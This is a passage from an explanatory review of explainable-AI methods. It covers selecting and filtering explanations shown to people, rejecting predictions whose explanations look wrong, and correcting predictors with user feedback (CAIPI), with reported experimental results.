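Feng and Boyd-Graber tested this on 20 experts, who played 144 questions, and 20 crowdworkers, who played 60. Both groups did better with the selector than when they saw every explanation, a random selection, or only the advice on when to answer. Experts with the selector also beat the AI playing alone. Crowdworkers with the selector roughly matched the AI and did only slightly better than those who saw every explanation. Each experiment divided its 20 people among four or five conditions, so differences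 in skill could explain part of the results. The selector's choices for the experts took about 60 questions to settle, as many as the crowdworkers played.

This method needs no ratings, and it optimises the result an organisation cares about. *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (Kunz, Jirénius et al., 2022), a study of free-text explanations, gives another reason to prefer results to opinions. But the selector has to try combinations to learn which are unhelpful, and it needs to know the right answer soon afterwards. This works in a quiz, but a hospital may wait months for an outcome and can't experiment so freely on patients. In football the outcome is immediate, but one goal or miss shows very little about whether 30% was a good estimate.

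### Filtering written explanations

Another option is to generate several explanations and show the one people are most likely to accept. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2021) had the language model GPT-3 write five explanations for each question. Three annotators marked each explanation as acceptable or not, and a smaller language model learned to predict their verdicts. The table shows how often the chosen explanation satisfied all three annotators. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another.

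| How the explanation was chosen | CommonsenseQA | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 31% | 15% |
| GPT-3's most probable | 52% | 32% |
| Filter that sees only the explanation | 47% | 31% |
| Filter that also sees the question and answer | 60% | 39% |
| Best possible choice | 82% | 52% |

The filter did better when given the question, while REX usually did worse when given the input. This fits Stradiotti and colleagues' suspicion that they had too few labels. The filter started from a pretrained language model and was trained on about 4,500 explanations per task, whereas ULER had at most 1,400 per dataset. The filter also worked fairly well with new annotators, with its score falling from 39% to 35% on SNLI.

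For 18% of the CommonsenseQA questions, none of the five explanations satisfied everyone, so a strict system that chooses among explanations would still have to withhold some.

The bigger concern is that these explanations argue for the correct answer and don't describe how any model reached it. Using the same approach for attributions would be risky, because running several explainers and showing whichever attribution people liked best would favour plausible attributions over faithful ones. A filter like this could replace a rejector only if every candidate had already passed a faithfulness test.

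In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) reused the filter on other datasets and collected ratings of 1,560 explanations from 468 people. A larger version of the filter correlated with the ratings at 0.48, compared with 0.39 for the best of three rival metrics. This suggests that a model of human judgement can transfer to new data, which would save a lot of labelling. However, all the tasks involved checking whether one text supports another, so a rejector trained on football ratings may not work for loans.

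Yang and colleagues also used the filter to remove poor examples before training a model to write explanations. In one comparison, the average human rating of the model's explanations rose from 0.62 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, it rose from 0.59 to 0.61, but choosing the training examples at random gave 0.62.

### Correcting the predictor

Experts can also say in advance which features should matter. Researchers at TU Delft applied this idea to a scene classifier, which rejects an image when it used different features from those people expect. For example, it might reject a photo that it labelled "kitchen" based on a window instead of an oven. One list of expected features can be used for every kitchen, so nobody has to rate individual explanations. Like the feature lists in the March 2026 tests, this list covers only the faults that someone thought of.

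If people know which features the predictor shouldn't use, they can go further and fix it. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, introduced a method for this called CAIPI. (Teso is also one of the authors of ULER and REX.) The method works in rounds:

1. The system picks an informative unlabelled case, predicts its label and explains the prediction with LIME.
2. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label.
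3. If the prediction is right but the explanation relies on irrelevant features, the user marks those features.
4. For each marked feature, the system makes c copies of the case with the same label but a different value for that feature.
5. The system adds the case and the copies to the training data and retrains the predictor.

Suppose a doctor marks the type of X-ray machine as irrelevant for a high-risk patient. The system adds copies of the patient's record with other machine types, all labelled high-risk. A model that relies on the machine type will tend to get some of these wrong, so training pushes it towards other features. The per-feature feedback for ULER and REX looks similar, but it alters relevance scores to train the rejector and leaves the predictor unchanged.

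Teso and Kersting tested the corrections on a neural network that classified pictures of clothing:

| Copies per correction | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| 1 | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| 3 | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| 5 | 92.4% | 85.8% |

The first row shows the gap expected from a shortcut that stops working on the test images. The corrections removed most of that gap. A method that directly penalises the network for relying on the marked features did about as well, with 85.3% on the test images, but it works only for models with gradients.

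When a model persistently relies on a shortcut, correcting the model is better than rejecting its predictions. A rejector would keep withholding predictions for the same reason, while a corrected model can answer. But correction requires retraining the predictor, which isn't possible with many commercial systems. The user also has to be right, since marking a useful feature as irrelevant teaches the model to ignore it. And if the attribution is unfaithful, the user may never see that the model relies on the shortcut.

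User error is less of a problem when the prediction is about the user's own taste. *ELIXIR* (2021) applies the same idea to recommendations, which it explains using items the user liked before. Users give feedback on the recommended item and the item that explains it as a pair. The system uses this feedback to learn what they like, such as films with a particular actor, without asking them to state the preference.

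### Explaining rejections and abstaining on concepts

Stradiotti and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Artelt and colleagues that uses counterfactuals to explain why a system abstained. For the football model, such an explanation might be that it would have answered if the shot had come from 30 metres instead of 60. That kind of rejector assesses the prediction, and the counterfactual explains the abstention afterwards. An LtX rejector instead assesses the explanation of the prediction, but doesn't identify what was wrong with it. The two methods could be combined. Doctors who knew that the system had withheld a prediction because of its explanation might be less likely to read the abstention as a sign that the patient is healthy.

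Concept models that abstain are closer to LtX. A concept model first predicts properties that people understand, such as "webbed feet" or "red beak", and then uses them to predict the species of a bird. If it is unsure about the beak, it can abstain on that concept, ask a person, and use the answer in its final prediction. The concepts also serve as the explanation, so a wrong concept makes the explanation poor. However, whether a bird has a red beak is a matter of fact, so a team can train and test the model on photos with known answers. Relevance scores have no such known answers, so ULER and REX need people's judgements.
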